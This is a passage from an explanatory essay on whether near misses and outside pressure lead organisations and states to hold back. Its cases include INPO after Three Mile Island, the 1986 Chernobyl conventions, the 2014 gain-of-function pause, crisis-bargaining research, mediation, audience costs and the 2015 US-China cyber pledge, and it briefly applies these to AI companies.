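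There had been an earlier near miss at another plant. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that operators there had made the same mistake of turning off the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned that the error could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, but the warning led to no new instructions for operators.

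The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* groups most of the commission's recommendations under four themes that the political scientist Joseph Rees identified, including learning from experience. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The utilities did not wait for the NRC and, in December 1979, nine months after the accident, founded and paid for their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

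Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the best-known explanation, which is that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, so each company's future depended on the most careless one. Events soon supported this explanation. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the United States approved no new ones until 2012. Devanney, a blogger hostile to the NRC, points to a more direct tie, the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents and in effect made the plants one another's insurers.

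Because an accident at one plant would hurt every utility, each had a reason to want the others to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself. In an invented example with 50 companies, an accident costs the plant's owner $2 billion and each of the other 49 companies $100 million. Better training at one plant would cost $30 million and lower the chance of an accident there by one percentage point. The owner expects to save 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, so it doesn't pay for the training. The industry would expect to save 1% of $6.9 billion, or $69 million. If every company faces the same choice, they all gain from an inspector who can make each one pay for the training.

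INPO sends teams to every plant that include experienced people from other companies. A presentation on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the visits as intrusive and comprehensive, and says they hold plants to a standard of excellence rather than regulatory compliance. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decisions. Its reports are confidential. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the companies' chief executives meet privately once a year and see a ranking of performers from best to worst.

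Embarrassment is the mildest sanction. If a company does not improve, INPO can go to the company's board. This pressure has led to executives being replaced and can lead to a shutdown. A plant's rating also affects its insurance, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get any. Membership is therefore voluntary mostly in name. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, but a review by senior executives left it with more authority.

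The NRC stands behind INPO and can order a plant to close. The NRC had long believed it should regulate plants rather than people, because supervising managers closely might weaken their sense of responsibility for safety. INPO could judge the managers without that worry, since its inspectors came from the industry. Most American utilities also had a regional monopoly in 1979, so a company that shared a safety lesson with another did not risk losing customers to it.

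It is harder to say how much safer INPO made the plants. Rees's publisher describes "the surprising success of self-regulation", and no American power reactor has melted down since 1979. But meltdowns were rare before INPO too, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Confidentiality encourages plants to be candid with inspectors, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether highly rated plants have fewer dangerous events.

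INPO probably improved the daily running of plants more than it improved expensive equipment. POGO (1999), a watchdog group, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made, some of which the NRC had listed as resolved as early as 1978. One concerned the sump that recirculates cooling water in an emergency. Its failure could melt the core, and the problem had come back four times after it was officially resolved. POGO was criticising the NRC, but INPO's teams had also been visiting these plants for almost twenty years. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls Three Mile Island the industry's "first significant wake-up call", which implies that there were others.

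The case that the accident caused INPO's creation is much stronger. The companies acted together within months, and the earlier mistake with the emergency cooling serves as a rough control because the error and the supplier were the same. The accident wrecked a reactor and made the evening news, while the earlier mistake did no serious damage and drew little attention. Neither that mistake nor an engineer's memo led the industry to create an inspectorate.

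### Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions

Three Mile Island led to no treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and investigators found only failures that the United States could fix alone. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants. The United Nations-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reassessed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending review teams to plants whose governments invited them.

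Chernobyl was a disaster rather than a near miss. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material from Soviet Ukraine as far as Scandinavia and Germany. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in the first phase. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected high radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. Soviet officials gave a full account only in late August, at a meeting with the IAEA.

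A month after that meeting, governments adopted two conventions. The first obliges a state to warn others of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross its borders, and the second sets out how states can ask for and give help. Neither limits reactors or provides for inspections of them. Like the military notification agreements, the conventions required states to give up little, which helps explain why governments could finish them within five months of the explosion.

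The Option Space gives much of the credit to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, whereas it might have stayed away from a conference called by Western governments, and they might have distrusted one called by Moscow. The agency also had nuclear experts whom both blocs trusted and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The treaty banning landmines, by comparison, took 14 months even with a procedure designed for speed. The IAEA also had texts to build on, having published voluntary guidelines on assistance and notification in 1984 and 1985. By the first test of causation, then, Chernobyl turned guidelines that states could ignore into obligations, but it did not supply the ideas.

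An experienced agency was not enough by itself to produce binding rules. The IAEA was already in place when the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that the 1986 conventions had already established a duty to warn other countries, and Fukushima exposed no other gap as obvious.

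Nuclear operators responded separately, forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. It copied INPO's peer reviews and shared performance data across the Cold War divide. American companies had built the model after Three Mile Island, which hardly harmed anyone, so it was ready for use when Chernobyl, a far worse accident, made foreign operators' futures depend on safety at each other's plants too.

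### The 2014 pause on dangerous virus research

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories disclosed three lapses within weeks. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had handled anthrax samples that colleagues wrongly believed they had killed. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus. The CDC then revealed that it had accidentally sent a dangerous bird flu virus to another laboratory. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from these lapses.

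On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped releasing new money for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, in which scientists alter a virus to see what makes it more dangerous (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered projects likely to make influenza or the viruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals, or to help them spread more easily between mammals through the air. The government attributed the pause to that year's laboratory incidents in answers to common questions published in November (U.S. Government, 2014).

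The pause only loosely matched the incidents. It did not cover anthrax or smallpox, and none of the three lapses came from an attempt to make a virus more dangerous. Such attempts were already controversial. In 2012 two groups had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could pass between ferrets through the air, and Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the outcry led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. The 2014 lapses gave a new reason to act on this worry, because a laboratory that can lose track of smallpox can also lose an altered flu virus. The announcement still surprised many researchers and left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, though the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "really excellent news".

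The pause had wide exemptions. Scientists could continue studying natural strains, tracking flu outbreaks and running computer models. The head of a funding agency could exempt any project in writing if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Existing work under government contract stopped, but researchers with existing grants or no government money were only asked to pause. The NIH at first identified 18 projects that might be affected.

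The government promised to end the pause once it had adopted a new policy. It expected that to take less than a year, but it took more than three. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for proposals to create or use enhanced viruses that could cause a pandemic. A panel of the department's officials and experts reviews these proposals before an agency in the department decides whether to fund them. The NIH lifted the pause the same month. As with recombinant DNA, a review of individual experiments replaced the pause, and it covered only work that the department funded.

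### End conditions, inspectors and penalties

Both research pauses had an end condition, but different people decided when it was met. In 1974, the researchers who wanted to get back to work decided when the danger was under control, and they had already called for a conference early the next year. Officials made the decision for the 2014 pause, and they lost little by waiting. This probably explains much of why the first pause lasted seven months and the second lasted thirty-eight.

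No inspectors checked whether scientists observed either pause. In 1974, scientists who cheated risked disgrace among their colleagues, which was an effective deterrent as long as they wanted to publish. The penalty in 2014 was the loss of federal money, which threatened only those who depended on it. The 1986 conventions have no inspectors either, although the detection at Forsmark showed that a neighbour's instruments can do part of an inspector's job.

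Only the nuclear utilities set up regular inspections with escalating penalties, and they did so without halting operations. Their inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), needs no end condition because its members keep earning money while it monitors them. The utilities accepted inspectors from rival companies partly because those companies could not take their customers.

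## 1977–2025: external pressure in crisis-bargaining research

Utilities accepted INPO's inspectors and virus researchers paused their work partly because of external pressure. A leader who holds back after a close call may therefore be responding to outside demands as well as fear.

Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in crises between states. In *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing analysed historical crises as bargaining, in which parties exchange threats, signals and concessions because they want both to get their way and to avoid disaster. Later researchers built databases of crises, wrote formal models and ran experiments on voters. Their work covers pressure from the rival, from third parties such as mediators, and from the public at home. Very little of it isolates near misses, so most of the evidence below is indirect.

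### Danger as a bargaining tool

A government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, because it would probably destroy itself too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed using "the threat that leaves something to chance" instead. A government can put bombers on alert or send warships close to the other side's, which makes an accidental war a little more likely. The rival must then decide whether to end the danger by giving way, and the side that can tolerate more risk wins.

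Suppose a government would gain 1 if its rival gave way and lose 19 in a disaster, compared with giving way itself. If r is the chance of disaster, holding out is worth (1 − r) − 19r, so the government should tolerate a risk of up to 5%. A rival with the same gain that would lose only 9 should tolerate up to 10%. If the risk keeps rising, the government with more to lose gives way first.

Such contests produce close calls, which show how much danger each side will accept as well as how much danger there is. If a near miss leads the first government to double its estimate of the loss to 38, it will tolerate a risk of only about 2.6%. A rival who notices this has a reason to push harder, so frightened leaders have a reason to hide their fear.

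Kennedy and Khrushchev had both deployed forces in ways that made the close calls of October 1962 possible. When a missile brought down Anderson's plane, Washington could not tell whether Moscow was showing resolve or had lost control of its officers. An American concession might have invited more pressure if Moscow was showing resolve, but both sides needed to stop quickly if it had lost control.

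In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when they could divide the prize and avoid the losses of war. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. A can expect 0.5 of the prize from war and B can expect 0.3, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If a near miss persuades both that they would lose twice as much, the range widens to between 0.4 and 0.8. The wider range makes a deal easier to find but also gives the two sides more to argue about.

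Fearon gave two main reasons why states miss such deals. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. A near miss that both can see may help, because both learn of the same danger at the same time. The other is a commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot trust its rival to keep a deal, for example because the rival is growing stronger and will soon be able to demand more. A near miss does little about that, because the rival's fear today will not make it keep to the deal once it is stronger.

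Private information need not lead to war. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) show in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* that two states can reach a peaceful agreement through offers and counteroffers as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. After a close call, then, much depends on whether leaders feel they have gained time or are running out of it. Sechser points out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that larger demands carry a greater risk of war, so a state that tries to exploit its rival's fright by demanding more may bring the danger back.

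### When the risk of an accident calls for more force

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, shows that states that know a clash could turn nuclear by accident only sometimes use less force. In his model, two nuclear-armed states dispute something valuable but not vital to either. The defender chooses how strong a conventional (non-nuclear) force to field, which sets p, its chance of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way.

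A war in the model can end at any moment in victory for one side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. Lopsided wars end quickly. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for misread maps, faulty warnings and attacks on the wrong command post. To deter the challenger, the defender's p must reach both of these thresholds:

p_C = αv_C / (c_C + nN_C)

p_D = 1 − αv_D / (c_D + nN_D)

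In this model, v is the value of the prize to each side, c the ongoing loss from fighting, N the loss in a nuclear exchange and n the rate at which such accidents happen. The constant α reflects how quickly conventional wars end. Above p_C, war is not worthwhile for the challenger, and above p_D, the defender would rather fight than give way.

To illustrate the effect of a higher accident rate, take the invented values α = 1, c = 10 and N = 100 for both sides, and a prize worth 8 to each. With no risk of an accident, the thresholds are 0.80 for the challenger and 0.20 for the defender, so the defender needs an 80% chance of winning. If the accident rate n rises to 0.02, the thresholds become 0.67 and 0.33, and the defender needs only a 67% chance. But if the prize is worth only 3 to each side, the same rise in n moves the thresholds from 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.25 and 0.75. The defender then needs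 more force than it would without the accident risk, because the danger has made it less willing to fight and the challenger knows it.

A near miss would work like a rise in n if it persuaded both sides that accidents are more likely than they had thought. Schram finds that a higher n makes war less likely overall, which supports the hope that danger restrains states. But in some of the cases where a higher n brings peace instead of war, the defender has given up the prize, and in others it has built a larger army. A defender that can choose the level of accident risk will sometimes choose a higher one, since danger can be a cheaper deterrent than soldiers. A state that wanted this extra risk would be slow to repair the fault behind a near miss.

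The model also implies that a state that expects to fight has a reason to use overwhelming force, to end the fighting before anything can go wrong. Schram reads the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 this way. The Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to encircle Budapest and defeated the revolutionaries in eight days. When Khrushchev's son later asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that perhaps "they simply did not have time to do so". India acted similarly in 2019, when it ended the autonomy of its part of Kashmir. It sent in 40,000 to 45,000 more soldiers and police and cut off telephones and the internet, which left Pakistan with few ways to respond.

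Both cases fit the model, but they do little to test it. As Schram acknowledges, a government has many reasons to end a revolution quickly, and nobody outside the Indian government has seen its deliberations. The results also depend on the assumption that the danger of a conflict comes from how long it lasts. If a sudden, massive attack is itself more likely to set off a nuclear response, overwhelming force would increase the risk. The political scientist Robert Powell assumes that adding forces always raises the danger, and he finds that nuclear risk leads states to use less force, as India and Pakistan did near Kargil in 1999. Schram's model also leaves out the Cuban missile crisis, in which the danger arose without a war.

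### What rivals do in the next crisis

Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, found that states that had failed in one crisis tended to bargain more coercively in the next. If close calls taught rivals to hold back, we would expect them to become more cautious with each crisis. Leng studied 18 disputes, three in a row between each of six pairs of roughly equal states. He coded what each side did and compared its bargaining from one crisis to the next. He expected states that had succeeded to repeat what had worked. He argued that leaders see a crisis as a test of power and resolve, so they blame a bad result on having shown too little of either.

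The Soviet missile build-up after Cuba fits this pattern. *Crisis Learning Games* (Leng 1988) later used game-theory models of nuclear and non-nuclear rivals to show why the tougher approach is likely to go wrong. If each side has resolved to be firmer than last time, neither will get the concession it expects.

In *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002), Michael Colaresi and William Thompson reached a similar conclusion from more cases. They used the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises between states since 1918, and treated crises between the same states as a series instead of as separate events. Among rivals, earlier crises made further crises and escalation more likely.

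These results count against the idea that fear teaches restraint, but the way researchers choose their cases makes the results look worse. Leng included only pairs of states that had three crises, so his sample left out any pair that frightened each other in their first crisis and then settled their quarrel. His six pairs also give only twelve steps from one crisis to the next. Colaresi and Thompson have more cases but a related problem, because the most hostile pairs will have many crises and a high risk of war whether or not one crisis makes the next worse.

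*Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) introduces a database of near crises, which it defines as confrontations that lack one essential condition of a full crisis. A near crisis differs from a near miss because it may never have come close to disaster. The database might still help by letting researchers compare rivals who went on to a crisis with those who did not.

States may also have good reasons to arm after a crisis. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win, even after allowing for conventional strength. He argues that superiority increases the risk a state is willing to run. If he is right, it can be rational for the loser of a crisis to build more weapons. However, several pairings can come from the same crisis, so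 they provide less evidence than 52 independent cases would. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a different set of cases, threats meant to make another state change its behaviour, and found that nuclear states were no more successful than others.

I. William Zartman, a scholar of negotiation, gives the strongest reason to expect the opposite of what Leng found. In *Ripe for Resolution* (1985) and later work, he argued that enemies begin serious talks when they reach a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can win by escalating and both are suffering. An "impending, past, or recently avoided catastrophe" makes such a moment more likely, because both sides see that their pain could suddenly get much worse. They must also believe they can negotiate a way out. Zartman did not claim that ripe moments always lead to talks, and he recognised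 that pain can make some people fight harder.

Critics object that scholars recognise ripe moments only after the talks have begun. Researchers can answer this objection if they find beforehand, from what leaders say or write, that both sides think they cannot win. Leaders' beliefs may also explain how Zartman and Leng could both be right. A state that thinks it lost because it was too weak will want to be stronger next time, but two states that both think strength would not have helped have a reason to talk. Kennedy and Khrushchev were somewhere between these two situations in the spring of 1963, when they were negotiating over nuclear tests while still building missiles.

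### Settlements under outside pressure

Mediators may carry messages between the parties (facilitation), propose terms, or use threats and rewards to push them into a deal (manipulation). *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared the three styles in crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did most to bring about formal agreements and end the immediate crisis, while facilitation, the mildest style, did most to reduce tensions lastingly.

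*Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley 2008) explains why quick agreements might not last. A mediator helps the parties find terms both can accept, but they accept them partly because of its threats and rewards. Once the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, they may be left with a weaker agreement than they would have reached on their own. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen made a related argument about wars in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005). Fighting shows each side what it can expect to win, so when outsiders stop it early, the two sides still disagree about what each would win. Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires reached under strong outside pressure were more likely to break down.

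Such an agreement can hold for years and then collapse, as one with North Korea did. In June 1994 the United States was considering an attack on the country's nuclear reactor site when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and obtained a promise to freeze the nuclear programme. The two governments signed an agreement in October. It stopped North Korea from making plutonium at the site for about eight years, so it would have looked like a success after five. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

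That difference between early and late results underlies a dispute about the statistics. In *Sticks and carrots for peace* (2021), Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg reanalysed the published evidence that heavy-handed mediation does long-term harm. They found that crises with manipulative mediation had more stable outcomes than unmediated ones. The advantage weakened with time and became statistically insignificant after several years, but it did not turn into a disadvantage. Milder mediation made no apparent difference, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding in favour of facilitation.

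Beardsley (2021), in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, accepted that milder mediation has a less positive effect than he had reported, but maintained that almost all his original findings still stood. The two sides were measuring different things. Suppose an unmediated peace has a 5% chance of breaking down each year. A mediated one has a 2% chance in each of its first five years, while the mediator is paying attention, and an 8% chance each year after that. After five years, 90% of the mediated settlements and 77% of the unmediated ones survive. After ten, about 60% of each survive. The mediated peace does become more fragile from the sixth year, as Beardsley says, but it has not done worse overall in those ten years, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to mediate.

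After a near miss, the extra years may be the main benefit. Five quiet years can be enough for a new leader to take office or for engineers to fix a warning system. The extra time will help less if the rivals spend it preparing for the next confrontation.

It also matters whether the pressure ends. Beardsley's book *The mediation dilemma* includes Carter's diplomacy in the Middle East among its cases. Carter pressed Egypt and Israel hard before they signed their peace treaty in 1979, and the treaty has lasted. The United States has continued to give both countries large amounts of aid, so the reward for peace has continued too. However, *Coercion and third-party mediation of identity-based conflict* (Eriksson, 2019) describes a tension between the coercion that may be needed to finish a deal and the parties' need to feel that the deal is their own.

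These comparisons don't reliably show what effect mediators have. Mediators may go to the most dangerous crises, which would make their agreements look fragile even if the mediators did their work well. But leaders may also accept a mediator when they have already decided to compromise, which would make the mediator look more effective than it was. Beardsley (2010) explains in *Pain, pressure and political cover* that a mediator can take some of the blame for a concession that voters dislike, or persuade them that it was wise. Rohner, an economist who reviewed the research on ending armed conflicts, concludes that a causal effect of mediation has been hard to establish.

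Political cover may have mattered in the Cuban missile crisis. As a secret part of the settlement, Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, said in 1987 that Kennedy also had a plan for the UN secretary-general to propose the missile exchange publicly if the secret offer failed. Accepting a UN proposal would have been easier for Kennedy than appearing to give in to Khrushchev. He never had to use the plan, and Rusk was recalling it 25 years later.

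### Voters and protesters

Leaders may find it hard to step back from danger if voters will punish them for it. In 1994, Fearon called this punishment "audience costs" and argued that it makes public threats more believable, because a leader who would suffer for backing down is less likely to bluff. It could also keep two leaders from backing down once both have made public threats.

Michael Tomz tested the idea in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked American adults to judge a president's response to one country's invasion of another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to stop the invasion and then did nothing. About 33% disapproved of the president who stayed out and 49% of the one who did not follow through, so the empty threat raised disapproval by about 16 percentage points. Tomz assigned the stories at random, so differences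 between the two groups of respondents cannot easily explain the gap.

Historians and political scientists have doubted how far the result applies to real crises. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers for *Audience Costs* (2012) and found little evidence that such costs decided any of them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to escape from, and that voters care more about the policy than about whether the leader was consistent. Participants in an experiment see a clear threat and a clear retreat, whereas real presidents work hard to avoid both. Kennedy's secret promise about Turkey is one example.

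A near miss may help a leader back down with less public disapproval. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that Americans punished a president much less for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. A close call is unusually good information of this kind, but if the leader has to keep it secret, the retreat looks like weakness.

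Audience costs can hold leaders to promises of restraint as well as to threats. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Jack Levy and colleagues found that respondents disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops, though less than they disapproved of one who promised to intervene and then stayed out. So domestic opinion probably gives leaders some reason to keep a public promise of restraint, but less reason than they have to carry out a threat.

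Protesters try to change what a government does rather than hold it to what it has said. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) draws on his case studies of American protests against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s and against the arms race in the 1980s. He finds that protest strongly affected what governments discussed but had little effect on the terms they negotiated. Eisenhower preferred other arms control ideas, but protests at home and abroad convinced his administration that it had to give priority to ending nuclear tests. The 1980s movement never won the nuclear freeze it demanded, but it led Reagan to negotiate sooner than he intended, because he had wanted to modernise the American arsenal first.

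Knopf also says protesters can help a sympathetic president win the Senate's approval at the end of the process. He took part in the freeze movement as a student, so he had a personal reason to hope that it mattered, but his conclusion is modest. The test ban supports that conclusion, because the fallout protests never settled the dispute over inspections.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

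The United States and China made a joint commitment in 2015 under strong external pressure and without a near miss. For years American companies had complained that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with such theft. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed him to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of the companies that benefited from them. By the end of August, a few weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit, newspapers reported that Obama was about to use the order against Chinese companies.

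Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for urgent talks. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments, and no sanctions followed it. Its terms required more of China than of the United States, which said that it already did not steal secrets for its companies.

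*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) helps explain why withholding the sanctions mattered. A threat works only if the target believes it will escape punishment by complying. If Obama had imposed sanctions after the pledge, Xi would have had little to gain from keeping it.

The hacking did fall. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reported that 72 groups it thought were based in China or served Chinese state interests broke into about 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The criminal charges of May 2014 fit that date better, and so may changes inside China, where Xi was reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officers, some of whom may have been hacking for private profit. The hackers may also have become better at hiding, in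 which case the actual fall was smaller.

Another security company, CrowdStrike, said it had detected attempts to hack American technology and pharmaceutical companies within weeks of the announcement, the first a day after it. Accusations grew as relations worsened. In November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, alleging they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

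Most likely, American pressure contributed to a decline that had already started, and the pledge gave China a respectable way to continue it. The restraint had visibly weakened within about three years. This resembles what Beardsley expects of agreements that depend on an outsider's pressure, though here the rival applied the pressure and there was no mediator. Detection was also slow. A company may take months to find an intruder and longer to prove who sent it, which weakens the threat of retaliation that cooperation in repeated games requires.

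### From states to companies

Companies that compete over a dangerous technology face both of Fearon's problems. Each knows more than its rivals about its own products, and none can be sure that a rival will hold back once it has a lead. Unlike states, companies in the same country can make contracts that a court will enforce. A promise to pause would be much firmer if breaking it meant paying damages. However, competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to delay their products, and a contract won't restrain a rival in a country whose courts will not enforce it. A government can remove the competition-law obstacle by requiring the pause itself.

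Regulators can also give executives cover, as mediators do for politicians. A chief executive who wants to stop a risky project may find it easier to tell investors that the regulator insisted. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the regulator caused a company to stop, because the company may have wanted to stop already. The research on mediation suggests watching what the company does when the regulator's attention moves elsewhere. INPO's inspections of nuclear plants have continued partly because the plants always need insurance, so the pressure on them does not depend on public alarm.

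Investors are a weaker counterpart to Tomz's respondents, who disapproved of a president for breaking his word even though many of them had no stake in the outcome. Investors may forgive a broken promise that makes them money. Employees are better placed to enforce a pledge because they can see whether the company is keeping it, and skilled ones can leave for a competitor or tell a journalist. If Knopf's findings carry over, employees will find it easier to make a company discuss safety than to decide what it agrees to.

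The research on brinkmanship applies least to AI companies. Companies do not normally threaten each other with a shared disaster to win a concession, so one company has less reason to read another's accident as a show of resolve. A company may still learn a commercial version of Leng's harsh lesson if it pauses after a close call, loses customers and decides never to pause again.

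## 1987–2025: whether people learn from close calls

The states that Leng studied learned from their crises, but mostly to bargain harder. Other scholars have asked whether nuclear danger can teach rivals to cooperate. In *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), the political scientist Joseph Nye examined how the superpowers' beliefs about nuclear weapons had changed with experience. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government uses new information to pursue the same goals more effectively, from complex learning, in which it recognises that its goals conflict with one another or with its chosen means, and revises its priorities.

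The United States showed simple learning when it repaired its warning system after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because its goal was still reliable notice of a Soviet attack. Complex learning would have meant concluding that American safety also depended on the Soviets not fearing an American attack. Reagan's November 1983 diary entry about reassuring the Soviets comes closer to complex learning.

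Nye thought the US and Soviet governments had come to share some beliefs, particularly that they had to keep nuclear weapons under tight control and stop them from spreading. They agreed much less about which forces made deterrence stable. Simple learning, in which a government changes its methods but not its goals, may be enough to set up a hotline, but giving up weapons that a government still values probably requires a change in its goals.

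A new policy does not prove that anyone has learned, because voters may have replaced the leader or the leader may have wanted the policy all along.

### How organisations read their close calls

Leaders usually hear about a close call from the organisation that nearly caused the disaster. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines what such organisations learn, using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces to compare two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and where there is little time to stop one failure from causing the next. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that very rarely failed. They attributed the safety of these operations to leaders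 who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and a habit of learning from mistakes.

No country had ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident, which seemed to support the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many close calls that outsiders had not known about. On 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

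Sagan concluded that the organisations had learned much less from such events than the Berkeley theory would predict. It was often unclear what had gone wrong, officers who admitted a mistake risked blame, and secrecy kept units from sharing lessons. Leaders also had an interest in describing a close call as a success. After the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, a senior Pentagon official argued that the system as a whole had worked properly because people had caught the machines' error. More crudely, the Air Force history counted Maultsby's stray flight as a complete success.

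The Pentagon official had a point, since people did catch the error. But an official could say the same after even the narrowest near miss, because something always stopped the disaster. Hong Kong's accident investigators avoid this problem by asking how effective the remaining defences were.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a claim his group never made, that good management could rule out accidents. He said the group had described how some organisations achieve very low failure rates. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed the Berkeley work in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), wrote that reliable organisations treat a near miss as a sign of danger. In one of their examples, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's flight deck. The ship diverted its airborne planes until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a formal commendation the next day.

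Both sides may be right about the organisations they studied. A carrier launches and lands aircraft many times a day, so its crew soon sees the results of a careless habit. Nuclear commands have never fought a nuclear war, so they have to learn from exercises and rare scares.

An organisation can also move from one pattern to the other. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes Peter Madsen's study of problems during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was weak, and reporting improved when managers put safety above other goals. A fall in reported near misses can therefore be a bad sign. In *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, Jung and colleagues (2021) found that staff in hospital radiation departments do not report all near misses equally. Staff there can see a near miss both as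 a failure they avoided and as a sign that they nearly failed.

### Experiments on near misses

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. Students and NASA staff read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

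In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover and choose each day whether to drive it. One forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe storm, and a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried about a 38% risk of losing them. The researchers told half the students that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. In a 2011 article for *Harvard Business Review*, they reported that about three-quarters of these students chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

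If the rover had survived three storms, the students who drove had some reason, though a weak one, to think the estimated 40% risk per storm was too high. At that risk, the rover had only a 22% chance of surviving all three. But a gap of about 60 percentage points is a very large response to such weak evidence.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from this effect. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters, and found that participants who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to a press release on Newswise, both groups chose less insurance after a near miss, and in some cases none. In the second part of the research, people who had earlier escaped harm by chance were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

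A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using stories about a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and a deep-water oil rig. According to their summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur" underestimate later danger and take more risks, while those who see a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions.

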